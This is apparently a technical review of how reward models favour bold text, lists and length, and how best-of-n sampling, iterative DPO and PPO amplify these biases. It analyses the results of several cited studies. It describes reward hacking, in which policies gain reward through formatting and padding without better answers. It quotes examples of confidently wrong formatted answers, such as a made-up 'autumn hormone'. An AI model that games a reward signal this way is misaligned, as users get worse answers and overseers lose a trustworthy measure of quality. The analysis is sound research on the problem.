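Formatting probably avoids most of this problem because it is closer to a single decision. A model that has written one bold label tends to write the next one in the same way, so an answer formatted from start to finish is not much rarer than one that begins with formatting. Correctness doesn't persist in the same way, since a correct first step does little to prevent later mistakes.

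### When a worse answer wins

A formatted answer still has to outscore its rivals, and the simplest model of how it does so is

score = quality + bonus for formatting

When a reward model adds a bonus for formatting, best-of-n picks a worse, formatted answer over a better, plain one whenever the gap in quality is smaller than the bonus. In an invented example with two candidates, the plain one has a quality of 7.0 and gets no bonus, so it scores 7.0. The formatted one has a quality of 6.7 and a bonus of 0.5, so it scores 7.2 and best-of-n returns it. If its quality were 6.2, it would score 6.7 and lose.

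A larger pool can make this worse. Suppose that every plain answer to a prompt has a quality of 7.0 and every formatted one 6.7, with 40 percent of answers formatted as before. A single sample has an average quality of 6.88. With a pool of four, the average drops to 6.74, because the pool usually contains a formatted answer, and a formatted answer always gets the highest reward. With a pool of 16, the average is about 6.70.

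But the loss from a fixed bonus is limited. The winner's score is at least as high as the quality of the best answer in the pool, so its quality is at most 0.5 below that answer's. When quality varies widely between samples, a larger pool adds much better answers, and that gain can easily exceed the loss. If formatting earned a small, constant bonus and the rest of the score were accurate, best-of-n would still be well worth using.

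The weak point in that defence is the assumption that the rest of the score is accurate. The bonus only has to exceed the difference in quality as the reward model measures it, and on a difficult question that difference may be close to zero even when one answer is right and the other wrong. Even a small formatting bonus can then determine which answer is selected.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* gives an example in which FsfairX scored two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer correctly explains that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. The other is longer, has several paragraphs and bold phrases, and attributes the change to a non-existent "autumn hormone". The false answer scored −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468.

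Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.0156 means only a 50.4 percent chance that a judge would choose the false answer. Best-of-n ignores the size of the lead, so it would return the false answer whenever these two scored highest. The lead may be an artefact of rounding, since the printed scores are consistent with 16-bit arithmetic, where 0.0156 is the smallest step between numbers of this size. The example also doesn't show which feature helped the false answer, because it differs from the correct one in length and paragraphs as well as bold text. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals most closely associated with five such features, the correct answer led by 0.0625.

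Larger pools give a reward model more chances to make this kind of mistake. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows an answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 for a school mathematics problem about laundry. The answer is laid out in numbered steps, but it halves the wrong person's total and gives a difference of 50 pounds instead of 100. It also omits the marker that the instructions required before the final number. Yu and colleagues attribute the high ranking to the reward model's bias toward verbose answers. The numbered steps may also have raised the score, but a single example can't separate the two effects.

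These problems come from the reward model's ranking errors, not from selection itself. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. But it also proves that in policy training, a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than a less accurate one.

### How large was the bonus?

Minimal pairs did not show how large the bonus for bold text was. The best-of-n results give some idea of its size, because best-of-n sampling compared every formatted answer with the rest of its pool.

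Formatting seems to have been far from decisive. If Llama used bold text 42.8 percent of the time on every prompt, a pool of eight answers would contain at least one bold answer 99 percent of the time. A reward model that put bold text above everything else would then almost always select a bold answer. The reward model biased toward both patterns selected one 51.9 percent of the time, with up to 256 answers to choose from.

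We can make a rough estimate of the bonus for bold text by assuming that the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve, that every prompt has the same 42.8 percent rate of bold text, and that bold text adds a fixed amount to the score. The winner of a pool of 256 typically scores about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. At that score, a bonus of b standard deviations multiplies the odds of bold text by roughly exp(2.8 × b). The odds rose from 0.75 to 1.08, a factor of 1.44, so the bonus is about 0.13 standard deviations. That would be a very small part of the 2.8 standard deviations between a typical winner and an average answer.

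The assumption that prompts are all alike is doing a lot of work here, and it is surely false. A request for a comparison of five laptops invites bold labels, while a request for a haiku does not. For a feature that is either present or absent, the formula from Shapira and colleagues can be rewritten as

shift = n × p(1 − p) × (average U^(n−1) with the feature − average U^(n−1) without it)

Here p is how often the policy uses the feature on that prompt. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50 percent and falls to zero when the policy always or never uses the feature, because every sample in the pool is then the same in this respect.

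Suppose that only a quarter of the prompts produce an even mix of bold and plain answers, and that Llama's answers to each of the others are all bold or all plain. The 9.1-point rise must then come from that quarter, where the share of bold winners would have to rise from 50 to about 86 percent. Under the same bell-curve assumption, that requires a bonus of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, more than four times the first estimate. The overall percentages are compatible with either figure. Both may also overestimate format bias, because they include any part of the rise that occurs because lists and bold text accompany better or longer answers.

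More than half of Llama's ordinary answers had no bold text, so on average selection had plenty of room to add formatting, contrary to the objection that Llama already formats too heavily for selection to add much. But if those answers came mostly from prompts on which Llama never uses bold text, selection could not have changed them. The rate of formatting on each prompt would show whether this was the case.

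The measure is also coarse, because an answer counts as bold whether it has one bold word or thirty. The percentages would not have changed even if selection had favoured heavily formatted answers over lightly formatted ones.

### Measuring quality alongside formatting

Showing that formatting is easier to exploit than quality requires measuring both, and the experiment measured only formatting. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the winning answers were better or worse than the ones they replaced, so true quality may have risen along with the formatting, stayed level or fallen.

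A decisive experiment would use questions with checkable answers, to avoid relying on another judge with the same bias toward formatting, and would report both accuracy and formatting at every pool size. For open-ended questions, people could grade copies of the answers with the formatting removed.

The most informative step would be for the researchers to strip the formatting from every answer in a pool, score the stripped copies with the same reward model, and pick a winner again. This would need no new answers. Where the two winners differ, formatting decided the outcome, and the difference in their quality is the quality lost to format bias on that prompt. Averaging this loss over prompts would give a direct estimate instead of guesses about bonuses. As with minimal pairs, the main risk is that the editing leaves traces.

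Recent studies have enough samples to measure formatting in the answers that reward models select. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) starts from 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. For each pool size n, the researchers drew n answers at random, used a reward model to pick one, and repeated this 1,000 times to get an average accuracy. They tested six reward models from the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking. All six chose from the same answers, so any difference in their results comes from how they score answers. Counting bold phrases and list items in the selected answers would take almost no extra work.

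Accuracy can fall under this kind of selection. Yu and colleagues tested pools of up to 512 answers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and the open reward model OASST. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which such a decline is inevitable. But readers can't tell from an accuracy curve alone how much of the decline is due to formatting, or from Zhang and colleagues' curves whether accuracy declined at all.

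Shapira and colleagues come closer to connecting the two, though they studied sycophancy instead of formatting. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the reward model gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. They then ran best-of-n on fresh samples from an ordinary chat model. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and fell on the prompts where it had favoured correction.

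That design would suit formatting well. Researchers could use minimal pairs to sort prompts by whether the reward model scores the formatted version higher, then check whether larger pools move the winners in the predicted direction in each group. In the sycophancy test, every agreeing response was also wrong, so measuring agreement also measured harm. A list can be the best way to answer a question, so a formatting test would need a separate measure of quality.

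The test would also need to track more than one feature. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with best-of-n or policy training on at least two starting policies, and tracking length, expressed confidence and sycophancy along with true quality. They surveyed 30 published attempts to remove biases, and none reported all the evidence they consider necessary. They don't include bold text or lists among the features to track, though these are the easiest to count.

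## Online iterative DPO with the same reward model

DPO changes the policy's weights, so the extra formatting remains even when the reward model no longer chooses the answers, unlike in best-of-n sampling. Zhang and colleagues first tried a single round, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 UltraFeedback prompts, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy to favour the best over the worst. They did this with each of the four reward models from the best-of-n experiment. All four tuned policies used more bold text and more lists than the original, including the one tuned with the baseline reward model, which was trained without planted pairs.

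Llama-3-8B-Instruct already formatted about half of its answers, which made it an awkward starting point. For the online experiments, the researchers switched to Llama-3-8B-SFT, which Dong and colleagues had instruction-tuned but not preference-tuned. Only 0.37 percent of its answers contained bold text, which is three answers if the figure comes from the 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

### The training loop

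The reward model was the one with planted pairs for both patterns. In each round of iterative DPO, the current policy generated five answers to each of 20,000 new prompts, and the reward model scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair, and DPO trained the policy on these pairs for two passes with β = 0.1. The updated policy then became the reference model for the next round.

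The three online rounds used 60,000 prompts and 300,000 scored answers in total. The offline run used the same number, scored by the same reward model, so both runs got the same amount of feedback. In the offline run, however, the starting model wrote all 300,000 answers before any training. Because those answers came from the starting model rather than another chatbot, unfamiliar data can't explain any difference between the runs.

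Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO, and compared all three with two models released by other groups. Dong and colleagues built one with iterative DPO, and the other came from OpenRLHF, an open-source training library. Both started from the same Llama-3-8B-SFT. In the table, the bold and list columns give the percentage of answers that contain each feature. The AlpacaEval win rates include a statistical correction for length. MATH, like GSM8K, is a set of math problems, and HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks.

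| Model | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37 | 26.96 | 10.2 | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.42 | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.06 | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.76 | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 |
| Dong and colleagues' iterative DPO | 41.5 | 48.74 | 31.3 | 82.1 | 30.9 | 64.0 |
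| OpenRLHF's PPO | 7.85 | 57.44 | 33.39 | 74.1 | 30.6 | 67.7 |

Iterative DPO produced more than six times as many answers with bold text as offline DPO. The gap for lists is smaller, at about 11 points, but too large to be chance on 805 prompts. PPO also produced far more bold text than offline DPO, but its lead on lists is only 2.1 points, which could easily be noise. Only the bold text result therefore supports the claim that PPO exploits formatting more than offline DPO.

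Evidently, none of this requires planted pairs. Dong and colleagues built their model to be a good chatbot, using a reward model trained on a broad mix of public preference data. The chatbot used more bold text than any of the three policies that Zhang and colleagues trained from the same starting model. Zhang and colleagues credit FsfairX to the same project as the chatbot. On minimal pairs, FsfairX chose bold text more often and lists less often than the planted reward model did. Dong and colleagues' policy likewise wrote more bold text and fewer lists than Zhang and colleagues' iterative policy. With only two policies to compare, this is only suggestive.

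### What the benchmark scores say about quality

On AlpacaEval, the iterative model's win rate tripled, from 10.2 to 33.06 percent. This may not mean that the policy became a much better assistant, because GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured bold text on minimal pairs. Correcting for length does not remove this preference. The benchmark and the reward model therefore share a bias, and a policy that exploits it to raise its reward will probably also gain on AlpacaEval.

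Formatting is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Offline DPO more than doubled the win rate while bold text rose to only 4.2 percent of answers, although the share with lists rose by 18 points. The change from offline to iterative DPO is more informative. It raised the AlpacaEval score by 11.6 points and the share of answers with bold text by 22.7 points. GSM8K rose by 1.1 points, or about 15 problems out of 1,319, and MATH fell by 0.7. HumanEval fell from 63.4 to 62.8 percent, a difference of one programming task.

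The tests with checkable answers therefore show no sign that the extra rounds made the policy more or less accurate. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their offline and iterative models. The iterative model scored 8.8 points higher on AlpacaEval, but only 0.9 higher on GSM8K and 1.2 higher on HumanEval. Most requests to chatbots don't involve school mathematics or short programs, though, and answers to open questions may have become clearer or more complete in ways these tests would not detect.

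The GSM8K score rose from 76.9 to 80.5 over the whole iterative run, which is probably more than noise, but most of that rise had already appeared in the offline model. With PPO, the score fell to 73.6, even though the model used nearly as much bold text as the one trained with iterative DPO. The amount of bold text is therefore a poor guide to how training affected math performance.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that AlpacaEval can mislead. They could reach 44.84 percent with other settings, compared with 31.3 percent for the model they released, but scores on the academic tests then dropped significantly. They chose which model to release by having people read answers to randomly selected prompts. They also report that the released model scores 37.2 percent when GPT-4 judges it under a different configuration. That 5.9-point difference is about half the gain that Zhang and colleagues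 got from online training.

### Why the formatting builds up over rounds

Zhang and colleagues found that after one round of iterative training, on 20,000 pairs, the policy was about as biased as the offline model trained on 60,000. Their AlpacaEval scores were also similar, at 20.72 and 21.42, so tripling the data made almost no difference when the same model had written all of it. The iterative policy's score then rose to 28.34 after the second round and 33.06 after the third.

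The paper attributes this to online methods continually exploring and adapting to new data, which lets them exploit the reward model's biases more efficiently. This explanation is plausible but imprecise. A calculation from the published rates, not included in the paper, gives a better idea of what could be happening.

#### More contrasts in each round

DPO can learn about bold text only from pairs whose answers differ in it, and such pairs are scarce at the start. If 0.37 percent of answers contain bold text, a pool of five has about a 2 percent chance of containing at least one bold answer. That chance rises to 19 percent when 4.2 percent of answers contain bold text, which is roughly the rate after one round, and to 79 percent when 26.9 percent do.

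Even a pool with a bold answer often yields no contrast, because the bold answer may rank in the middle and drop out. Suppose for the moment that the ranking has nothing to do with bold text. The chance that exactly one of the two chosen answers is bold is then 2p(1 − p), where p is the policy's rate of bold text:

| Source of the pairs | Rate of bold text | Pairs | Pairs that differ in bold text |
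|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0.37% | 60,000 | about 440 |
| Iterative DPO, round one | 0.37% | 20,000 | about 150 |
| Iterative DPO, round two | about 4.2% | 20,000 | about 1,600 |

The third round must have had even more contrasts, between 1,600 and 7,900 if the policy's rate by then was between 4.2 and 26.9 percent. Offline data stays at the starting model's level however long training runs, because it never includes the updated policy's responses.

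A related result exists for reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how one training step changes the probability of a given answer. Leaving out the noise, the change is

change in probability = learning rate × current probability × net push from the sampled answers

The net push on an answer adds up how much each sampled answer was rewarded or penalized, weighted by how strongly training on that sample affects the answer being pushed. The paper calls these dynamics "replicator-like", after the equation biologists use for competing types in a population, where a type spreads in proportion to how common it already is. In the simplest version, the rate p of a feature such as bold text changes in proportion to p(1 − p), so the same push would raise it about 11 times as fast at 4.2 percent as at 0.37 percent. The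 derivation doesn't cover DPO, but in DPO on freshly sampled pairs, a feature must also appear in the samples before training can favour it.

But the number of contrasts can't fully explain the amount of bold text. The offline run had about three times as many contrasts as round one and produced a similar amount of bold text. Also, 150 contrasts, not all of which favoured bold text, seem few for a rise from 0.37 to 4.2 percent. The policy may have learned some of its bold text indirectly. A model that writes more numbered lists will also write more bold labels, since the two often appear together in the text it learned from.

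#### A multiplier on the odds

In the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, a reward bonus b for bold text multiplies the reference model's odds of using bold by exp(b/β). This may explain why extra offline data stopped helping. More pairs from the same starting point can bring the policy closer to this target, but only resetting the reference model changes the target.

In the offline run, bold text rose from 0.37 to 4.2 percent, which gives an estimated odds multiplier of 11.8. With β at 0.1, that corresponds to a bonus of about 0.25 points, so under the Bradley-Terry model the judge picks the bold version 56 percent of the time. In the best-of-n results, the lower of the two rough estimates of the bonus was 0.13 standard deviations, and the best of five answers typically leads the worst by about 2.3 standard deviations. A bonus of 0.13 standard deviations would make the bold answer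 the preferred one in about 57 percent of the pairs that differ in bold text. The two estimates come from different policies and both treat all prompts as alike, so their close agreement is partly luck. Still, a slight tilt toward bold text in the labels seems to be enough to make it much more common.

If each of three rounds multiplied the odds of bold text by 11.8, the odds would rise about 1,600-fold, and the share of answers with bold text would go from 0.37 to 86 percent. The iterative model reached 26.9 percent. For lists, the same calculation gives 80 percent, and the model reached 55.6 percent. The calculation therefore greatly overestimates the use of both features.

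The shortfall comes after round one. If that round ended near 4.2 percent, the odds of bold text rose by a factor of 11.8 in the first round and by an average factor of only 2.9 in each of the next two. By this measure, the pressure towards bold text was weakening, even though the rate rose by about 4 percentage points in the first round and by nearly 23 over the next two combined.

Part of the reason is probably that the multiplier applies to each prompt separately, and some prompts, such as a request for a one-word answer, hardly ever call for bold text. The model from Dong and colleagues reached 41.5 percent from the same start, so the ceiling must be at least that high. With a ceiling of 45 percent, the same arithmetic predicts 42 percent after three rounds, which is still too high. A ceiling of 30 percent would predict 29 percent, close to the real figure, but it is too low to allow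 for Dong and colleagues' result.

The advantage of answers with bold text may also have shrunk. In the first round, the few answers with bold text were probably longer and better organized than the others, and the reward model would have ranked them higher for those reasons as well. After a round of training, most answers are longer and better organized, so bold text no longer marks out the better ones, and the remaining advantage is closer to the bonus for bold text alone. This is a guess, but scoring the round-two and round-three samples with their bold text removed would test it by showing how much of the advantage remained.

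A third possibility is that later rounds stopped further from their targets than round one did. The exact solution is where unlimited training would end, but DPO makes a limited number of small updates, about 310 per round if each round trains only on its own 20,000 pairs in batches of 128.

### Fresh samples or a moving reference model?

Unlike offline DPO, iterative DPO trains the policy on its own recent answers and also replaces the reference model every round. Replacing the reference model loosens the penalty on total drift, so some of the gap between the two methods could come from this change rather than from fresh samples.

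In the ideal case, three rounds at β = 0.1 with resets lead to the same policy as one run at β = 0.033 without them, because both multiply the odds by exp(3b/0.1). An offline run with a third of the penalty would therefore be a fairer comparison, as would an iterative run that kept the starting model as its reference throughout. Zhang and colleagues reset the reference model because it gave better results on prompts like those in training. That is a sensible reason for a developer, but resetting makes the experiment harder to interpret.

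Dong and colleagues kept the original reference model in every round, and their policy still reached 41.5 percent bold text, so heavy formatting can arise without resetting the reference model. With a fixed reference model, the ideal target stays the same across rounds, and a bonus of about 0.53 points would be enough to account for the 41.5 percent. A bonus of that size gives roughly a 63 percent chance of winning a comparison, which is a mild preference by the standards of the reward models tested on minimal pairs. Dong and colleagues also pair the best and worst of eight answers instead of five, which sharpens the contrast within each pair.

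This doesn't settle what caused the gap in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, because the reward model was different too. Comparing DPO with PPO has a similar problem. PPO sampled fresh answers in batches of 1,024 and kept the penalty on drift, but its initial penalty coefficient was 0.01, a tenth of the value for DPO, and a weaker penalty permits more drift with or without fresh samples. There is good evidence that online training, as ordinarily run, produces more formatting than offline training on the same number of scored answers, but much weaker evidence about which part of online training is responsible.

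Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers, who include co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report verifying it on several training pipelines and models. They think the subject is currently dominated by qualitative arguments. Their main concern is misaligned traits, where knowing the pressure would let developers address the cause.

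The same question applies to bold text, though it is harmless by comparison. The bonus of 0.25 points estimated above includes everything that favoured answers with bold text: the bold text itself, the lists and extra length that came with it, and any real improvement. Correcting the reward model for bold text would help a great deal if most of the pressure came from the bold text itself. But if most of it came from length, the policy would still write long answers, probably with bold labels in them.

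### Length in iterative DPO

Researchers noticed that iterative DPO produced longer answers before they looked at bold text. Offline DPO also lengthens answers, as *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found on all three datasets it tested. Dong and colleagues observed that the iterative framework makes this problem worse, and in 2024 two groups tried to limit it.

Dong and colleagues first checked their reward model for length bias. They had the starting policy write several answers to each of 2,000 prompts and measured the correlation between length and reward. It averaged 0.06, compared with 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, another open reward model. They then ran iterative DPO with each reward model. The policy trained with UltraRM-13B wrote answers about 14 percent longer, as one would expect from the higher correlation, and scored lower on most of the academic tests. The researchers suspect that UltraRM-13B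 may have favoured programs full of comments that look helpful but are of no use to a person.

The run with UltraRM also reached a lower training loss. Dong and colleagues suggest that UltraRM's labels were more consistent and easier to learn, whereas their own reward model gave a more complex signal. A simple preference for length would have this effect, because the policy can predict such labels well without learning anything difficult. A falling loss is therefore not evidence that the answers are improving.

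Their remedy was to subtract a penalty from the reward before ranking the answers:

adjusted reward = reward − 0.001 × number of characters

An extra thousand characters thus lowers the reward by one point. Answers became 42 percent shorter, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.3 to 38.1 percent. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests where a language model also judges the answers, the win rate fell from 29.1 to 22.1 percent. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours long answers, and the UltraRM model, which writes longer answers, did beat the concise one there. But difficult requests may also need longer answers, and their figures don't rule that out. The GSM8K score fell by 1.9 points and the HumanEval score rose by 1.9, so the penalty had no clear effect on accuracy.

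Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report a much more extreme case in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They tuned OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, against Starling, a 34-billion-parameter reward model. Like Zhang and colleagues, they reset the reference model each round. By the third round, the average AlpacaEval answer had grown from about 1,400 characters to 5,600, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. They also describe meaningless repetition and overly complex reasoning.

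One of their examples is a response explaining why the moon is visible during the day. It consists of numbered points, each opening with a bold label, and includes the claim that a full moon is much easier to see in daytime. This is backwards, because a full moon rises around sunset and sets around sunrise. The example also shows why length and formatting are hard to study separately, since the policy had added bold labels, list items and words together.

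Liu and colleagues put their penalty inside the DPO loss instead of the reward. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the loss becomes

−log σ( β × preference margin + α × (length of A − length of B) )

Ordinary DPO tries to increase the preference margin, which is how much training has raised the log-probability of A relative to B. Length is in tokens and α is 0.02. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the length term adds 2 to the total, so the loss is lower and the pair changes the policy less. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the term subtracts 2 and the pair changes the policy more. The labels stay the same, but pairs in which the shorter answer won have more influence on training. The researchers left out the penalty in the first round because answers were still shorter than is typical of leading models.

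These are the results after one round of DPO, and after three rounds with and without the penalty:

| Model | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| DPO, one round | 30.4 | 29.6 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO | 57.6 | 45.5 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Iterative DPO with penalty | 50.3 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

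MT-Bench has 80 questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers. The paper's text gives the unpenalized model's length-controlled win rate as 12 percent, but this was probably meant to be 12 points below the raw rate, as in the table.

Without the penalty, two more rounds nearly doubled the raw win rate on AlpacaEval but lowered the scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The length-controlled win rate also rose by 16 points, so anyone who looked only at AlpacaEval would have seen steady progress, even after correcting for length. With the penalty, answers stayed at about 2,000 characters and MT-Bench improved, although Arena-Hard remained slightly below its level after one round.

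The length penalty did not prevent a loss of accuracy in mathematics. GSM8K went from 72.0 percent for the original model to 73.7 after the first round, 66.4 after the second and 65.8 after the third, while the average reward of the training answers rose throughout. The fall came in the second round, which was the first to use the policy's own answers. The first round had used pairs from an existing dataset. Fresh samples alone can't explain the fall, since GSM8K rose in the iterative runs of both Dong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. The reward model is a likelier cause. Dong and colleagues make a similar argument about UltraRM, which was poor at judging reasoning and produced a policy with lower scores than their own reward model did. A length penalty removes one way of gaining reward without improving the answer, but it doesn't make the reward model better at judging mathematics.

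## Training on length alone

PPO favoured long answers even when nobody had planted a bias towards them. By 2023 researchers knew that RLHF made answers longer, but they mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go* (October 2023), Prasann Singhal, Tanya Goyal, Jiacheng Xu and Greg Durrett used ordinary preference data and measured how much of the reward gained in training came from extra length. They then trained policies with a reward that depended only on length.

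The policies were instruction-tuned Llama models with 7 billion parameters. The reward models were trained on three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to open questions, labelled by people. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums, where upvotes determine which answer is preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies that a language model wrote under different prompts, some of which asked for an unhelpful reply.

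All three datasets slightly favor long answers. Always picking the longer answer matches the label 55.7 percent of the time on WebGPT, 59.6 percent on Stack and 63.1 percent on RLCD. The reward models favored length much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

PPO then lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The researchers capped answers at 256 tokens, so nearly every Stack answer must have reached the limit.

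### Reward within a length and reward from moving to longer answers

A policy can raise its reward by writing better answers of the same length or by writing longer ones. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the tuned policy's. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers.

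Suppose a model's short answers score 0 on average, its long answers score 1, and 80 percent of its answers are short. Its average reward is 0.2. After training, short answers score 0.1, long ones score 1.1, and 80 percent of answers are long, so the average is 0.9. The average rose by 0.7, but answers of a given length improved by only 0.1, so about 14 percent of the gain came from something other than length.

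In the real runs, the non-length share was 2 percent on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack. The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks, because the tuned answers were so much longer that few length buckets held answers from both models. With a KL penalty three times as strong, answers grew only to 120 tokens, the lengths overlapped more, and the share was 15 percent on WebGPT, 19 percent on RLCD and 57 percent on Stack. Stack's share is high partly because its answers started near the length cap and had little room to grow.

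Longer answers may have been better even when the share is low. If a policy learns to add a useful second paragraph, the reward for that paragraph counts as a gain from length.

### A reward that only counts tokens

For the central test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The reward depended only on an answer's length. It was 1 at the target length and fell on either side, and an answer half as long as the target earned 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD.

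They judged the results with AlpacaFarm, a panel of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models. The panel compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates in percent, with average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58 (230) | 58 (257) | 63 (94) |
| PPO, length only | 56 (118) | 59 (252) | 64 (98) |
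| PPO, length only, no KL penalty | 53 (167) | 58 (248) | 51 (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48 (141) | 57 (249) | 52 (117) |

The token counter did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. With 500 prompts, gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

A simple preference for long answers among the simulated annotators can't explain the 56 and 64 percent. The last row gives the results of a test in which the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt from the starting model and kept the longest, which amounts to best-of-n sampling with a token counter as the reward model. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those of the length-trained policy but did no better than ordinary answers from the starting model. Training for length must therefore also have changed what the answers contained.

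Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the advantage of training on length alone. The easiest way for a model to reach a target length is to repeat itself, but the starting model rarely writes repetitive text, so the penalty is larger for repetition than for added relevant detail. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD were much longer and the advantage mostly disappeared, which fits this explanation. The penalty may therefore limit padding better than it limits bold text, which a chat model already writes often.

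The control is imperfect, though, because the longest of eight samples may well be a rambling one, whereas training shifts the policy's typical answer. The Stack results also don't support the account, because every method there came close to the length cap and won by about the same margin.

The WebGPT reward model had learned little except length, judging by how little reward the policy gained within a length bucket. On Stack, about half of the gain in reward had nothing to do with length, yet the policy still did no better than one trained on a token counter. We can't tell from the win rates whether the other features that raised the reward were worthless or the simulated annotators failed to notice them.

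The printed examples show both real improvement and padding. Asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After ordinary PPO, the policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options at length. Asked how to detect an unplugged power cord on Symbian, an old phone operating system, the tuned policy gave a detailed answer for Android that opens with a bold phrase. Its answer about differences between men's and women's speech in Korean has three numbered points with bold labels. The starting model used no bold text in its answers to these last two questions. The examples are too few to measure a trend, but they suggest how bold text can appear as answers get longer.

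### Countermeasures that mostly failed

The researchers next tried four changes to PPO itself to stop answers from getting longer: a stronger KL penalty, an explicit penalty on length, leaving long answers out of the updates, and rescaling the reward by its running average and spread. The length penalty stopped PPO from raising the reward on WebGPT and Stack, and leaving out long answers had the same effect on Stack and RLCD. In the runs where the reward did rise, it was always lower than with standard PPO, and answers were still longer than the starting model's.

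More encouragingly, WebGPT answers trained with the rescaled reward averaged 128 tokens instead of 230, and the annotators still preferred them to standard PPO's answers 49 percent of the time. About 100 of the 130 tokens that standard PPO had added therefore made no difference the annotators could detect.

The researchers tried a seemingly more direct remedy, changing the reward model's training data. They discarded pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT this removed the correlation between length and score, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely above chance. Accuracy also fell on Stack, from 70 to 61.9 percent, and on RLCD, from 80 to 73.1 percent.

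Some drop in accuracy is expected, because balancing leaves fewer pairs to learn from. A model that ignores length also loses an easy source of correct predictions if the longer answer is preferred more often in the test pairs, as it is in the datasets. But a model that was good at judging content should have stayed well above 50 percent, so the WebGPT model had evidently learned little besides length. The problem with the RLCD model was instead that its scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length after balancing.

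Balancing worked on Stack. The policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and the annotators preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57 percent of the time. PPO can therefore improve answers while shortening them, provided the reward model has learned to reward something other than length. Stack's labels come from programmers' upvotes, which may track features that are easier to learn than the ones the WebGPT labels track.

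Length seems to have dominated because the reward models learned mostly from a small set of easy pairs, and learned from them to favor longer answers. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data and recorded the difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, meaning that the models never learned to tell the answers apart. Their confident predictions usually favored the longer answer, and nearly all their confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. Larger reward models, built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, were only slightly more accurate.

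Whether PPO lengthened answers depended on the reward. The researchers also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, where a brief refusal is often the safest reply. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it didn't make answers longer. The outputs eventually became strange in other ways, so this reward model had shallow biases too.

### Length without a separate reward model

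DPO has no separate reward model, but it still lengthened answers on the same three datasets: from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) investigated why DPO lengthens answers in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and separately on summaries of Reddit posts.

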